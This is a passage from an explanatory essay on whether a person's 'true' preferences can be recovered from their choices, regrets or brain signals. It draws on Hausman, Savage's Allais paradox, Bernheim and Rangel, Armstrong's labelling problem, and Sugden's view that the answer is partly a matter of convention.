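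The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that we can sometimes tell what a person would prefer without assuming an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above?* (Beck, 2022) summarises his argument that a person who generally cares about their health and always regrets eating too much sugar would choose fruit if they were fully rational. The argument relies only on what the actual person cares about and regrets.

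Infante and colleagues answered in *'On the Econ within'* (2016) that regret can depend on context too. Joe regrets the cake when he notices his waistline in a mirror. But if he had reached the cafeteria without enough money for the cake, he might have regretted having to eat the fruit. If someone asked him which of these moments shows his true self, that question would also be asked in a particular context. The objection applies equally to Armstrong's proposal to trust regret, unless a person's regrets mostly agree, as they do in Hausman's example, which is why it is convincing.

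Beck offers another defence, that purified preferences could be the preferences a person would have if their attitudes met standards of consistency that they themselves accept. This avoids the bad psychology of assuming that a hidden mental process produces those preferences, but a person can often become consistent in more than one way.

Leonard Savage had this experience with the Allais paradox. He preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. Under expected utility, the first preference requires

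u(500,000) > 0.1u(2,500,000) + 0.89u(500,000) + 0.01u(0),

which rearranges to

0.11u(500,000) + 0.89u(0) > 0.1u(2,500,000) + 0.9u(0).

This is the opposite of the second preference, so Savage had to change one of the two to be consistent. He decided to change the second, but changing the first would have made him equally consistent.

Bernheim and Rangel's method is less vulnerable to the criticism because it allows conflicts between choices to remain. Thoma (2020) argues that the method can be defended if economists rethink the foundations of welfare measurement and stop relying on hidden preferences. Bernheim now says that people may form an overall preference only when they have to choose, by combining the many aspects of an experience. This view answers the objection about the inner agent, but it does not provide the definite advice that Thaler and Sunstein wanted.

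### Would it help to look inside the brain?

Armstrong distinguishes three levels of access to a person or machine. With outside access, an observer can find out what it would do in any situation. With inside access, the observer can also see its parts and how they interact. With labelled inside access, the observer also knows what the parts are for, such as which hold beliefs and which hold preferences.

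Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, and the parts of one mechanism can be labelled in different ways. Suppose observations feed into two parts of a machine, and both parts feed into a third that selects actions. An observer could label the first two parts "beliefs" and "preferences" in either order without changing how the parts are connected. Armstrong thinks that favouring simplicity works well for inferring a mechanism from behaviour, but not for choosing its labels.

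We can narrow down what to label a belief or a value by saying more about what each does. For example, people should correct their beliefs when they learn the facts. In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II*, Armstrong considers a quantity in a poker player's head that changes with her opponent's behavior. If she adjusts it correctly whenever she learns what cards he had, it is probably an estimate of his hand. Someone who could see this would have evidence about whether she called because she expected to win or because she expected to lose.

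A part's connections to other parts can also help settle whether it counts as a value or a belief. In the word game Codenames, one player gives the clue "aquatic" for "dolphin", and his teammate guesses "New York". She may have misunderstood him, or she may be losing on purpose. If she guessed using the same model of him that she uses whenever she thinks about him, misunderstanding is the better explanation.

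Neuroscientists have found brain signals that partly separate value from expectation. Brian Knutson and colleagues (2005) scanned people's brains while they waited to win or lose money, and varied both the amount and the chance of winning. Activity in the nucleus accumbens rose with the amount they could gain. Activity in part of the prefrontal cortex also reflected how likely they were to gain it. Other signals combine amount and likelihood. Philippe Tobler, Christopher Fiorillo and Wolfram Schultz (2005) found that dopamine neurons in monkeys responded more strongly to cues that predicted larger or more likely rewards. A combined signal might be the same for Ann and Ben, because the product pL is the same for both, but a signal that partly separates value from expectation might distinguish them.

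These labels also depend on assumptions. Knutson and colleagues could connect a signal with the size of a gain because they had set the amounts themselves and could assume that people want more money. That assumption is very plausible, but it didn't come from the brain scans, and it is the same kind of assumption that a helper makes about Ann. A signal that tracks amounts of money in a laboratory may also fail to measure how much someone dreads illness.

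Bernheim and Rangel show how brain evidence can still be useful. They argue that repeated use of an addictive drug disrupts a brain system that learns which cues predict rewards, so the system forecasts rewards incorrectly when a user sees those cues. Bernheim and Rangel would therefore discard choices made in the presence of the cues and rely on others, such as decisions to commit in advance. The neuroscience supports the claim that the forecasts are wrong, but the decision to ignore choices based on wrong forecasts comes from their theory of welfare.

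A brain scan would probably help less in Dora's case. Suppose it showed that the display makes her pay more attention to the bottle. Infante and colleagues point out that the effect of attention is enough to explain such a choice, and that calling one distribution of attention "correct" adds nothing to the explanation. A scan might also show that she feels pleasure when she picks up the bottle. That would support her brother's view, but her friend could still ask whether that small pleasure was a good reason to buy it.

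### A fact to discover or a convention to choose?

*Debiasing or regularisation?* (Sugden, 2022) examines a method that both sides of this dispute could use. Health services sometimes ask people to compare treatments with uncertain results, and the answers are often inconsistent. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed fitting a version of prospect theory to the answers, then removing loss aversion and probability weighting so that only the utilities remain. Sugden thinks it is better to describe this as a reasonable way for a public body to construct the consistent rankings it needs than as a way to recover what each person truly prefers.

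Sugden argues that some questions about true preferences have no answer. Suppose you unexpectedly win a competition and can take either €100 or a gamble with equal chances of €250 and nothing. You could see both options as gains, or you could see the €100 as already yours and the gamble as a risk of losing it. The gamble looks better if you see both as gains. Sugden compares asking which view is correct to asking whether an ambiguous drawing really shows a vase or two faces.

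Those who think there is a fact about what a person values can reply that choices aren't the only evidence. Lewis included every physical fact about Karl, Hausman includes a person's concerns and regrets, and Veedrac's comments on Armstrong's work suggest that suffering is bad for Dora however an observer scores it. Armstrong's theorem about policies doesn't refute any of these views, since it concerns only what an observer can learn from behaviour. But their defenders still need to explain why this evidence should favour one account when parts of it conflict, as Joe's regrets do.

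Davidson took a middle position and compared the choice between equally good interpretations to the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius. The comparison is reassuring only if the interpretations differ as harmlessly as temperature scales do. The two accounts of Dora differ more seriously, because a friend would draw opposite advice from them.

The two sides agree about more cases than this suggests. Infante and colleagues accept that a household which pays more than it needs to for the same energy has probably made a mistake, because the tariffs can be ranked by price, independently of anyone's judgment. Similarly, once people have seen what Eve pays when she can count the contaminated bottles herself, few would deny that she wants clean water and misjudges the notices. The two sides disagree mostly about cases like the mugs, the cafeteria and the till, where there is no independent ranking.

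Whether there is a fact about what a person values affects what a helper should do next in those cases. If there is a fact about whether Dora values picking up the bottle, her friend should look for more evidence, for example by asking her. If there isn't, her friend still has a reason to ask, because Dora has a better claim than anyone else to choose the convention others will follow when acting for her.
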